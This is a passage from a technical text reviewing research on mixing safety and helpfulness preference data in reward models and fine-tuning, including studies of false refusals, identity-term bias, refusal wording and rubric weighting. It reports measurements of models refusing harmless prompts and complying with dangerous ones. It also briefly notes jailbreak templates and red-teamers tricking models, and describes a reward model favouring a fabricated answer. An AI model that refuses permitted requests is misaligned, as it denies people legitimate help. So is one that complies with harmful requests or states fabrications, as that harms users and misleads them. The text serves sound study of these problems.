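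Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse on the other kind than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which means they had learned something that reliably gives the wrong answer there. A model trained only on helpfulness prefers the more forthcoming response, which the safety labels usually reject on red-teaming prompts. A model trained only on harmlessness prefers the more evasive response and so gets the helpfulness comparisons backwards.

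For large models, average accuracy across the two tests rose steeply as soon as the mixture contained some of each kind of data, then stayed fairly flat. Small models improved more gradually and had a distinct peak in the middle, so a developer using one had to get the proportion about right. Larger models were also less sensitive when the researchers changed the weight of the harmlessness loss instead of the mixture.

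Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models are better at the first step. Another of their experiments gives this some support. They built a detector that measures how far a prompt's internal activations lie from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Without any harmful examples, the best version scored a random red-teaming prompt as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94%. Detection generally improved with model size.

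That result also shows that the sweep's test was easy. Ten examples were nearly enough because the two collections look so different, and a reward model could do well on both test sets by simply favoring refusal for every alarming prompt. The sweep shows that a large model can learn from both collections at once, but not that any particular proportion is safe for borderline prompts. It also measured only reward models, not the policies trained on them.

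Mixing different kinds of data isn't harmful in itself. When Bai and colleagues combined their dataset of helpful and harmless comparisons with a dataset of summary comparisons, large reward models did as well on each of the two datasets as models trained on that one alone. The summary comparisons don't reward the opposite of what the other data rewards, whereas data that favours refusing usually conflicts with data that favours answering in full.

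### Safety data in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes a test that held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000, or roughly 10% of the total. The models' safety scores rose, and their worst responses became rarer. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which Meta attributed to already having plenty of helpfulness data.

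False refusals did become more common. They remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on a set of borderline prompts, as the formula above would predict. The change barely affects the average because borderline requests are rare. If they make up one request in 200 and the model starts refusing an extra fifth of them, only 0.1% of all requests are affected.

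In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta compared many mixtures by how often the model gave a harmful response and how often it refused a harmless request. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe. The larger model also balanced the two error rates better, apparently because it was better at telling borderline prompts from harmful ones. These mixtures were for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses instead of learning from pairs, but the pattern matches the 2022 sweep. A proportion that works for one model may be wrong for a smaller version trained on the same data.

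### When more safety data lowers benchmark scores

Too much safety data may also damage general ability. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed varying amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and used DPO to train two instruction-tuned models on the mixtures. They measured safety as the share of responses GPT-4 judged harmless on three sets of prompts: the public safety dataset BeaverTails, a selection from WildChat's real chatbot conversations, and Bal-Safe, their own set of 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

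| Training | Benchmark average | BeaverTails | WildChat | Bal-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.673 | 95.4% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 0.673 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 70.9% |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 0.598 | 99.3% | 95.2% | 77.6% |
| Proposed recipe, 14,000 safety examples | 0.679 | 98.2% | 93.5% | 90.2% |

The first 20,000 examples made the model considerably safer without lowering its average benchmark score. Increasing the total to 60,000 brought a smaller safety gain and lowered the average by 0.075. The average for the other model, Qwen2 7B, fell from 0.793 to 0.710.

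Tan and colleagues call the benchmark average "helpfulness", but it covers exams, reasoning, mathematics and code. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. The drop was also strangely uniform, with ten of Qwen2's twelve benchmark scores falling by 8% to 12% of their previous value, across subjects as different as Chinese exams and arithmetic. The model may have started refusing exam questions, or the extra training may have damaged it more generally, but the averages don't show which.

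The number of general examples stayed the same and their share fell only from 93% to 81%, so the general data wasn't simply crowded out. The longer run had more safety examples and more training in total, and either could have contributed. The result is good evidence that adding safety data can substantially reduce helpfulness, but it doesn't establish 60,000 examples, or a share of 19%, as a general limit.

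The recipe proposed by Tan and colleagues looks better on almost every measure and uses fewer safety examples. It also varies the kind of safety data, with separate groups for prompts that mention something dangerous without malicious intent, prompts that have malicious intent but no explicit mention of danger, and prompts with both. Gains from prompts with only malicious intent levelled off after about 3,000 examples, while gains from explicit mentions continued for much longer. They think learning to handle explicit mentions depends on knowledge. For example, acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller and acetomorphine is heroin, so a model that doesn't know the difference risks either a harmful answer or a false refusal.

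Their recipe therefore uses 10,000 examples with explicit mentions, 3,000 with malicious intent and 1,000 with both. But it also replaces DPO with a modified version that uses reward scores to mask some of the training signal. The table doesn't include a standard DPO run on the same 14,000 examples, so it's unclear from the table how much of the improvement comes from the data. In a separate comparison at 14,000 examples, models trained with the modified algorithms were safer than those trained with the standard ones, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from the algorithm.

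### The same share with different safety data

Research on fine-tuning for a single task shows more clearly how little the share of safety data can mean by itself. Developers often train a safe general model further on a narrow task, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Mixing in some safety data is a common remedy. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples.

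They used supervised fine-tuning, so each safety example has one response rather than a preference pair. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response, averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests. DataRx is their method for choosing safety examples. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
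|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With BeaverTails examples chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| With Aegis examples chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

At the same 100-to-1 ratio of helpfulness to safety data, random examples from one safety dataset made Llama 3 much less safe, while random examples from the other made it safer. Zhang and colleagues blame the drop in safety on noisy examples in BeaverTails. A developer who recorded only "1% safety data" could not have predicted which would happen.

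DataRx looks for prompts that the model currently handles badly. It uses the model's internal activations to estimate how much the model's own response and the dataset's safe response each resemble a refusal, then selects the examples where the two estimates differ most. In a simpler experiment that supports this idea, the researchers split harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, and gave every prompt the same stock refusal as its training response. All three models became safer when trained on the prompts they had previously answered. Similarly, the preference losses give more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

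Some of DataRx's advantage over random selection comes from filtering the data to include only harmful requests paired with refusals. A rival method that uses the same kind of filter and then balances the examples across types of harm lowered Llama 3's rate with BeaverTails from 59.2% under random selection to 27.9%, which is still worse than using no safety data. DataRx's further reduction to 13.7% is better evidence for choosing examples based on what the model gets wrong.

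Zhang and colleagues also varied the ratio while training on grade-school mathematics problems. Adding more BeaverTails data, selected at random, made the models less safe. A little Aegis data greatly reduced harmful responses, but adding more sometimes increased them again, perhaps because the models learned the particular risks in the sample too narrowly. Across these runs, the safer models generally refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Better selection can make models safer with the same amount of data, but these results don't show that it avoids the increase in false refusals.

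### What a reward model keeps when it learns both

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined what happens inside a reward model that learns from both helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained each of six language models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, on its harmlessness data and on both, with three random starts per combination, which gave 54 reward models. The base models were three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a more recent family of small models, and the largest had 1.7 billion parameters.

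In each test, a reward model has to score a better response above one or more worse ones. For a harmless XSTest prompt, it has to score the answer above the refusal. The table shows the average percentage of correct choices.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
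| Offensive requests, should refuse | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| Misleading alternatives (LLMBar, neighbour) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

The harmlessness-only models were right on 5.8% of the XSTest prompts that deserve an answer, because they had learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the request. The helpfulness-only models nearly always preferred to comply with dangerous requests. Training on both helped with harmless prompts and offensive requests, but the mixed models still preferred the wrong response to most dangerous requests.

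In the LLMBar comparisons in the last row, where the worse response can look more helpful than it is, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly much more often. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as robustness to misleading responses. A simpler explanation is that these models chose whichever response looked less helpful. That would produce high accuracy on these comparisons and very low accuracy on ordinary instructions, where they were right only 15.9% of the time.

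To measure how much a mixed model keeps, Tanwar and Atanasova define retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the test cases that the helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|}$$

A score of 1 means that the mixed model is right whenever at least one of the specialists is. The score averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It ranged from 0.24 on misleading alternatives to 0.96 on ordinary instructions.

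The retention figures add little evidence of forgetting beyond the mixed model's accuracy. The two specialists often have opposite preferences, so at least one of them is right on nearly every pair, which makes retention almost the same as accuracy. On dangerous requests, for instance, the mixed model's accuracy was 41.6% and its retention was 0.43. Retention also counts the harmlessness model's correct guesses on trick comparisons as knowledge that the mixed model should have kept.

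The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero than the specialists', even when the mixed models chose the right response. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2022. Their mixed reward models were slightly underconfident, while models trained only on helpfulness predicted human choices with about the right confidence. Smaller score differences give the policy a weaker signal to learn from.

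### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the networks. A neuron here is a single unit whose activation depends on the text the model is reading. They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in each specialist. About half of the selected neurons appeared in both sets, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers.

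Switching these shared neurons off in the mixed models reduced accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons found in only one specialist's set reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Because the overlap is one half, the shared group is twice as large as each of the others, but that isn't enough to explain the difference.

Next, they copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model to see whether its accuracy rose or fell. They gave a score of +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, so the evidence for a conflict is weak there.

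Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. Their results also fit a less pessimistic explanation. If a neuron tracks how willing a response is to comply, the specialists would treat it in opposite ways, because one always rewards compliance and the other always penalises it. A capable mixed model could use the same neuron to reward compliance on some prompts and penalise it on others. Sharing a neuron would then be a problem only if the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

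### Model size and the dataset's own proportions

The models' small size probably explains much of the result. The next table gives each model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons of the same kinds it was trained on.

| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
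| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

In the SmolLM2 family, learning both kinds lowered the score by about 6 points at the smallest size and only about 1 point at the largest. This agrees with the 2022 sweep, in which the smallest models had the most trouble with mixtures. GPT-2 doesn't show the same trend, although the mixed version of GPT-2 large varied a lot between random starts. Three sizes in each of two families are too few to settle how the loss changes with scale, and the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

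Size doesn't remove every problem, and averages can hide those that remain. On the harmlessness tests, the largest mixed SmolLM2 averaged 72.1% and its harmlessness-only counterpart averaged 72.5%. But the mixed model was right on only 69% of dangerous requests, compared with nearly 100% for the harmlessness-only model. The averages were close because the mixed model scored 68% on harmless XSTest prompts, while the harmlessness-only model scored 4%.

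The dataset's proportions may explain some of these mistakes. About 27% of HH-RLHF's comparisons come from red teaming, so when a mixed model fails to distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones, the data biases it towards answering. The mixed models did resemble the helpfulness-only ones on ordinary instructions and trick comparisons, and they favoured complying with dangerous requests too often. But Tanwar and Atanasova never varied the proportion. A run with equal amounts of safety and helpfulness data might have done better on dangerous requests and worse on XSTest, or better on both. Only an improvement on both would show that the original mix was simply bad.

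### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Some conflict between helpfulness and safety would exist with any dataset. A request for instructions to build a bomb has no answer that is both complete and harmless, but a model can refuse it and still answer everything else. Requests whose purpose isn't clear from the text are harder. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix might come from a careful parent or from someone planning to hurt people. If the words are identical, the model has to treat both users alike, and neither more data nor a larger model can recover information that the prompt doesn't contain.

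Even then, the severity of the trade-off depends on which responses are available. A reply that names the dangerous combinations and explains how to avoid them, without describing how to produce a toxic gas, serves the parent well and gives the other user little help. Data that compares only full compliance with flat refusal exaggerates this conflict, because the model never learns that this kind of response is better than both.

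Much of the trade-off in these experiments seems to come from the data and from the models' limits. The reversed preferences in the 2022 sweep appeared when the data lacked one kind of comparison entirely, and they mostly disappeared in large models trained on some of each kind. In Meta's tests, the larger Llama 3 model had a better combination of harmful-response and false-refusal rates, so at least some of the smaller model's errors were avoidable. The policies that Bai and colleagues trained on both kinds of data remained very helpful, and harmful behaviour was much harder to elicit from them than from policies trained only on helpfulness data.

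The evidence for an inherent trade-off is weaker but worth taking seriously. The safer models in the *DataRx* experiment usually refused more harmless prompts, and the largest SmolLM2 model still chose wrongly on about a third of the XSTest prompts that deserved an answer. Both results could instead reflect a shortage of borderline examples. To test this, a developer could keep the share of safety data fixed and replace some of it with borderline pairs in which the answer is the chosen response. If false refusals fell but harmful responses increased, the model would only be trading one error for the other. If harmful responses didn't increase, the original data would have been responsible for at least part of the trade-off.

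## Missing comparisons and misleading associations within a category

A dataset can contain the right share of safety pairs and still teach a model the wrong rule. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 pairs start from a harmful request, which is the target number, and the rejected response always complies. If the chosen responses are all polite refusals, the model may learn to decline politely. If half of them are instead garbled text that labellers preferred only because it was harmless, training also rewards garbled text, even though the number of safety pairs is the same.

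A model can also learn misleading associations with particular words. If a religion's name appears mostly in attempts to provoke abuse, the model may learn to refuse any prompt that mentions it. HH-RLHF has both missing comparisons and misleading associations, partly because of one instruction to its labellers.

### Picking the more harmful response

In the red-teaming collection, workers picked the more harmful of two responses and continued the conversation from it. A worwho asked for help robbing a bank, and got one refusal and one rough plan, would choose the plan and reply to it. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons. Only the first was sure to show how the assistant handled a fresh request, because the assistant had often already misbehaved before the later ones. In helpfulness conversations, each turn built on the better response instead.

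Swapping the labels for training gives valid preference pairs, but it can't add a good response to a pair that had none. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. They nicknamed such replies, which try to talk the user out of the request, "hostage negotiation".

Bai and colleagues had chosen the instruction so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, which was useful for other research on harmful behaviour. They had tried the alternative in early trials, but workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response, and the confusion often led to errors. They still recommended that anyone training a harmless assistant should mainly collect conversations that continue from the better response, with clearer instructions.

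Differences in the models used to generate responses widened the gap. For helpfulness, the later collection stages added many comparisons between strong responses, which a reward model needs in order to learn finer distinctions. But the red-teaming data came almost entirely from the first stage, so it mostly reflected what the initial model could do.

This helps explain the early policies' stock replies, such as recommending therapy. A stock reply is better than a harmful answer, but the data contained few comparisons in which an even better reply was preferred to the stock one. The reward model therefore learned little about scoring thoughtful replies above stock ones, so training did little to move the policy toward thoughtful replies, which are harder to produce.

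Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This added no comparisons between a stock reply and a better one, and they still saw traces of the old behaviour in later samples. They hoped to solve the problem properly by collecting new data in which workers chose the best available response.

The helpfulness data also had a gap. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The assistant admits in the better response that it doesn't know. The reward model strongly preferred the other response, in which the assistant claims to have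 looked the answer up on a government website and gives 270 as the total number of electors. The real total is 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.

Anthropic researchers had written the misleading answer, while the reward model had trained only on responses from language models, so its training data may not have included a comparison in which workers rejected such a skilful falsehood. The labels may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Such choices can teach a reward model to favour links even when they don't work.

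### What the chosen "harmless" responses contain

To find out what the harmlessness labels reward, Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations and sorted the chosen responses into three categories. They then hand-labelled a random 10% (4,200) of the 42,000 chosen "harmless" conversations.

| Category | What the chosen response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
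| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, repeats or misunderstands the request, or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or insults a minority group, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

If the sample is typical, about 5,000 of the 42,000 conversations end in an acceptable response. Good examples of safe behaviour would then make up about 3% of HH-RLHF.

The harmful chosen responses may be correctly labelled, because a mild insult is better than a vicious one. A reward model can learn something true from that comparison. But it is a mistake to treat the chosen response as good in itself. A common recipe for DPO does this by starting with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which teaches the model to imitate the mild insult.

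The unhelpful responses are a problem even if a model isn't trained to imitate them. When a reply that misunderstands the question beats a harmful one, the pair is equally good evidence for rewarding harmlessness and for rewarding misunderstanding. A reward model can only learn to separate the two from pairs in which a clear refusal beats a confused reply. An acceptable response wins in no more than about 12% of the pairs, and some of those wins must have been over harmful responses rather than confused ones.

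Chehbouni and colleagues labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree. Some cases are debatable, since asking for more information can be a sensible response to an unclear request. But sampling error is only about one percentage point, and acceptable responses would still be a small minority even if a second reader disagreed with a fair number of the labels.

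The prompts varied as much as the responses. Automatic clustering sorted the red-teaming attempts into ten groups, including racist language, theft, harmful pranks, privacy, violence and drugs. One group wasn't adversarial and included a question about whether time only flows forward. Some workers asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, and others asked about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset has no severity labels, so pairs about alphabet soup and violent crime have equal weight in the loss.

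### Topics and identity terms

The two halves of HH-RLHF also cover different subjects. When Chehbouni and colleagues ran a topic model on each half, the only topic in common was small talk between workers and the assistant. The helpfulness half was about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, and the harmlessness half was about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. A model could therefore do well on both halves by recognising the subject, without judging what the user wants.

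The same is true of words for groups of people. The researchers counted 50 identity terms from an earlier study of bias in text classifiers. "Old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness half, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness half.

Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 7,300 helpfulness pairs that favour answering and 2,700 safety pairs that favour refusing. A religion's name appears in 0.5% of the helpfulness prompts and 4% of the safety prompts, which gives about 37 pairs that favour answering and 108 that favour refusing. The whole dataset favours answering by 2.7 to 1, but the prompts with this name favour refusing by nearly 3 to 1. To balance the pairs with this name using ordinary helpfulness data, the developer would need about 21,600 helpfulness pairs in total, or eight for every safety pair. The developer could instead add 71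 pairs that favour answering harmless questions about the religion.

### Refusal rates after DPO

To see what models learn from these patterns, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had no extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, followed by DPO, using three versions of the data: the helpfulness half alone, the full dataset, and a filtered dataset without any prompt that contained one of the 50 identity terms. They then sampled 25 responses to each XSTest prompt and searched them for phrases typical of refusals.

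| Model | Training data | Refuses safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
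| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness half of the data made every model refuse more unsafe prompts, but also many more safe ones. Some of these "refusals" were failures to understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from the GPT-2 trained on both halves, often in lines about not understanding the question, but in only 0.1% of responses from the version trained on helpfulness alone. The phrase search counts such replies as refusals, so the refusal rates for unsafe prompts partly measure how often the models said they didn't understand.

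To examine identity terms more closely, the researchers took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and swapped each of the 50 terms into every prompt, producing 2,500 prompts. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Because the prompts are otherwise the same, the group's name must account for much of the difference. The pattern broadly follows the terms' counts in the training data. It could also reflect associations GPT-2 had already learned from web text, although the version trained only on helpfulness hardly refused anything.

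Training on the filtered dataset is a test of whether the identity terms in HH-RLHF cause the problem, and the results are mixed. Filtering lowered false refusals for nearly every term, as the researchers expected, but on XSTest as a whole it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts. The gap between refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts hardly changed for GPT-2 (27 points before filtering, 26 after) or OPT (37 and 38), and it shrank for Pythia (28 and 22). The filtered models mostly refused less and did not get better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Deleting every mention of a group removes the misleading examples, but it also removes any harmless ones that could have corrected the association. Chehbouni and colleagues did not intend the filtered version as an improved dataset.

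Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Bai and colleagues' work. Half of them mentioned the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a related "alignment tax", as a drawback of safety. Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers use this tension to excuse failures that have nothing to do with it. The two goals conflict when a user asks for help planning a murder, but not when a user asks a harmless question about Muslims.

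### Contrast pairs

A more direct remedy is to collect pairs in which refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose a reward model scores responses so that

$$r(\text{refusal})-r(\text{answer})=a+b\,h$$

Pairs with harmful prompts, where the refusal is chosen, require only that $a+b$ is positive. Setting $a=5$ and $b=0$ satisfies them all, but the model then prefers refusal for every prompt. Pairs with harmless prompts, where the answer is chosen, require $a$ to be negative. Fitting both kinds requires $b > -a > 0$, so the model's preference must depend on whether the prompt is harmful.

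Nvidia built pairs of this sort for the reward model behind a 32-billion-parameter open model, as it explains in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025):

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe response | Harmful response |
| Harmless | Ordinary answer that passed a safety classifier | Unnecessary refusal |

Models don't always produce the right kind of rejected response without prompting, so Nvidia elicited them deliberately. For harmful prompts, it used jailbreak templates, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. It also sent prompts unaltered and used a classifier to find the harmful replies. For harmless prompts, it used templates with instructions to refuse. Five open models wrote candidate responses to every prompt. After filtering, Nvidia randomly picked one chosen and one rejected response.

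Using five models makes it harder for the reward model to learn one model's style instead of the intended difference. But the templates could introduce their own stylistic differences. If the unnecessary refusals are all curt and the chosen refusals are all courteous, a reward model could learn to penalise curtness rather than unnecessary refusal. Some of the harmless prompts also have to be borderline, or a rule based on alarming words could fit the pairs as well as the intended rule does.

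These pairs also don't fill Bai and colleagues' original gap. They compare safe responses with harmful ones, and answers with refusals, but not thoughtful refusals with flat ones. A developer who wants "hostage negotiation" needs pairs in which both responses are safe and the more useful one is preferred.

Nvidia also trained the reward model on two collections of general human preferences, so the effect of the contrast pairs is hard to isolate from the model's overall performance. Nvidia did measure a similar contrast on a different problem, in which its model sometimes tried to call a tool, such as a Python interpreter, when none was available. It generated 32 solutions to each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems and made about 50,000 preference pairs from them. When tools were available, the label depended only on whether the answer was correct. In one group of pairs without tools,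 any attempt to call one counted against the response.

After 50 steps of DPO, attempted tool calls on GPQA, a difficult science test, fell from 8.3% of responses to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. On a mathematics competition, attempted calls fell from 1.25% to zero. Both tests ran without tools, so they don't show whether the model still called tools when it should. Nvidia left this DPO stage out of the released model's training because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results.

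### How the wording of refusals affects false refusals

Even if a dataset includes the right comparisons, a stock phrase in the refusals can become a misleading cue. A typical refusal opens with a statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explains why the request is dangerous. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the statement from the explanation to find out which causes false refusals. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs.

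They trained four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests came in three versions: the statement alone, the reason alone, or the statement followed by the reason. They repeated the training with up to 2,048 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of borderline prompts, from XSTest and a similar test, OKTest, that each model answered. The first number in each cell is for 256 harmful requests and the second for 2,048.

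| Base model | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 → 18 | 40 → 34 | 65 → 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 → 43 | 52 → 48 | 76 → 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 39 | 48 → 43 | 68 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42 → 19 | 47 → 37 | 71 → 56 |

With 256 examples, the models answered 20 to 25 percentage points more of the borderline prompts when the refusal statement was removed from the usual format. Using eight times as many examples in the usual format lowered the share answered by only 4 to 10 points, even though safety data rose from 20% to 67% of the training set. The form of the refusal therefore mattered more than the number of examples, except when the responses contained only a refusal statement. In that case, the extra examples lowered the share by 28 points for Llama and 23 for Qwen, about as much as the change of form.

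The reason-only models remained nearly as safe. With 256 examples, they complied with at most 6% of the prompts in each of two harmful sets, compared with at most 3% for models trained on both parts. The two kinds of model did about equally well on four tests that included jailbreaks. Cutting each reason to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, preserved most or all of the benefit, so length doesn't explain the difference either.

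Reasons that named the requested action worked better than vague ones. Llama answered 75% of the borderline prompts after training on specific reasons, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", compared with 63% after training on reasons that mentioned only "this kind of behavior". Specific reasons tie the refusal to what the user wants to do, instead of fitting almost any prompt with an alarming word in it.

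Repetition seems to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason in the safety examples, the share of borderline prompts that Llama answered fell from 65% to 45%. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but it appeared only in those examples, so the model could learn to associate it with them. Replacing the standard refusal statement with 15 different wordings helped three of the four models, raising Llama's share from 40% to 55%, and made no difference to Gemma.

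In another experiment, they tied the refusal statement to single words. They started with reason-only responses to 256 harmful requests, each containing one of five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". For each word, they added a refusal statement to the start of only the responses to requests with that word, about 51 of them, and trained a version of the model on the full set. They then tested every version on 50 harmless questions per word.

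Averaged over the four models and five words, the share of harmless questions answered fell by 17 percentage points for the word with the refusal statements and by 6 points for the other words. About 50 examples were enough to associate refusal with a particular word, though some of the effect spread to the other words. Results for individual models and words are rough, since one question changes them by two points. Most of Llama's drop for "money" occurred whichever word had the statements.

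These associations may matter less in preference training, where refusals can also appear as rejected responses. In Nvidia's harmless pairs, for example, a stock apology would count against the response that contains it. But many developers fine-tune a model on example responses before they use preference pairs, and the model could learn the association then. Kim and Kim's experiments don't test how much of that association later preference training would remove.

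## Uneven influence among rubric criteria

A rubric with the right criteria and sensible weights can still produce labels that depend almost entirely on one criterion. A weight sets how many points a given difference is worth, but how often a criterion decides the winner also depends on how much the responses differ on it, how decisively the judge scores it, and how many other items reward nearly the same thing.

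### Equal weights and unequal spreads

Suppose a judge scores two responses on correctness and safety, adds the scores with equal weights, and marks the response with the higher total as preferred. Let $X$ be the difference between the responses' correctness scores and $Y$ the difference between their safety scores. $X$ and $Y$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, but $X$ has a standard deviation of 2 and $Y$ only 0.2, perhaps because most pairs contain two fairly safe responses.

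The label follows the sign of $X+Y$, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{label agrees with correctness})=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}$$

With these numbers, the label agrees with correctness about 97% of the time. Swapping the two standard deviations gives the figure for safety, about 53%, which is barely above chance. Deleting safety from the rubric would change only 3% of the labels, while deleting correctness would change 47%.

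In this setting, a criterion's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. If safety had ten times the weight of correctness, the two products would be equal and the label would agree with each criterion 75% of the time.

When criteria are correlated, as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2, a label's agreement with a criterion can overstate that criterion's influence. If the two gaps in the example had a correlation of 0.9, the label would agree with safety 87% of the time, but it would agree 86% of the time even if safety had no weight. Counting how many labels change when a criterion is removed is therefore a better test of its influence.

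Whether safety deserves ten times the weight depends on why its gaps are small. If the responses are almost equally safe, the label should follow correctness. If the judge gives a safe answer 5 and a dangerous one 4.8, the scores understate an important difference. If the gaps are mostly random scoring errors, a larger weight would make those errors determine as many labels as correctness does.

### Unequal reward gains

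A judge can also create unequal influence by being more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, analyse rubrics in which a model judge answers yes or no to whether a response satisfies each criterion. The score for response $i$ on criterion $k$ is

$$D_{ik}=\log\Pr(\text{Yes})-\log\Pr(\text{No})$$

A confident yes gets a large positive score, and a confident no gets a large negative one. The reward is the average score over all $K$ criteria.

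Let $z_{ik}$ be 1 if the response truly satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The criterion's reward gain is the difference between the judge's average scores in the two cases:

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}[D_k\mid z_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[D_k\mid z_k=0]$$

Every score then splits into a baseline, the gain and an error:

$$D_{ik}=a_k+\Delta_k z_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $a_k$ is the average score of responses that fail the criterion, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far this score differs from what the judge typically gives. A criterion with stated weight $w_k$ has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$.

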